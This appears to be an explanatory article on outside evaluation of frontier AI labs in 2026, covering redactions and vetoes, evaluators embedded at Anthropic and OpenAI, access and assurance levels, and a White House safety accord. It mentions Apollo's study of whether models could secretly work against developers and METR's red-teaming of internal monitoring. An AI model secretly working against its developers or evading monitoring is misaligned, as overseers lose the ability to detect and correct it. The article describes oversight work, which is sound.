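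METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers can treat a conclusion with caution if they know that its main evidence is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

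A veto is worse than a redaction, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review but neither blocked it nor redacted anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Still, a lab with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the others, so a favourable review is weaker evidence if the lab could have stopped it.

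Labs can also correct a report during a review, and readers may then never find out what was wrong. METR dealt with this in May by publishing two reviews. The first, which it recommended, covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its October and November reviews more than three months after the 15 July cut-off, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

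### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Banks don't choose their examiners, though, and Anthropic conceded that the parallel isn't perfect.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff office space, company computers and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have. OpenAI signed agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms.

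| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| Information the lab can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
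| Veto over publication | No | No, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | No right announced | OpenAI can request one |

The terms for METR come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Those for Apollo come mostly from the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI disclosed its right to request delays in its own announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

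Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, receives the most information. Those in the middle tier receive less but can publish without permission. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. So it's important to check an evaluator's tier before treating its work as independent.

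Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Its review covers four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other assignments. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

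OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the agreements fall well short of this. She objected to their narrow scope, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and thought that only two of the four could talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

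OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a month, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule is sensible because engineers can be wrong and a published rumour could do a lot of damage. Logs might not show whether the system was off, since at Anthropic the setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logging. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

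The approved list is harder to defend. OpenAI lets assessors see source code and training data, so the list seems to protect few technical secrets. It mainly lets the company control who can tell assessors about problems.

### Levels of access and assurance

Two papers from January 2026 propose standard ways to describe these arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and defines three levels that combine the first two.

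| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's inputs and outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as probabilities or activations, with substantial information | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

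The access levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Time matters as much as access, because evaluators need to repeat tests and fix their mistakes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest period in their scheme is more than 20 working days.

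Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
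- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An evaluator with AL3 access could study every weight in a model without learning that the lab had turned off the filters for its contractors. Finding that out requires auditing the company, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as models. METR's team at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than METR's October review was, but the team still has to take some of what it sees on trust.

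Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change. A verdict on July's models would then lapse automatically once the conditions changed.

Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could expect more work if labs adopted the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

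### Security, cost and independence

Labs have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack, and even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that people who work with several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. That could happen at METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restricts access to its models' architecture for this reason, though it generally tries to share the details when a review needs them.

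As a precaution, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the people working on an evaluation see the model's answers (METR, 2026). METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people to catch the team's mistakes.

These precautions don't remove the risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

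Most of these risks call for controls on how a reviewer sees the evidence, such as company laptops, temporary accounts, a record of every file she opens, and a reading room for the most sensitive documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such methods. None of these controls requires the lab to choose her questions or approve her conclusions.

Access also takes staff time, since someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check drafts for secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce this work. Even one or two outside reviewers can be very useful. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found weaknesses in a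 similar exercise at OpenAI.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it keep operating after a dispute with any one lab. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the lab's permission to see the evidence, and a lab that dislikes one review can choose a different evaluator next time.

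Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board does for the accountants who audit public companies.

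### The White House deadline

None of these proposals is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets out four layers of control: safeguards within the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

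The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the directors' committee review compliance by then.

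OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. They may well, because the accord requires little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the safeguards. One company could therefore give an evaluator a desk, a laptop and the right to publish, while another hires a consultancy to read its policies and report privately to the board. Both would have an external auditor by 31 December, even if neither auditor had started work.
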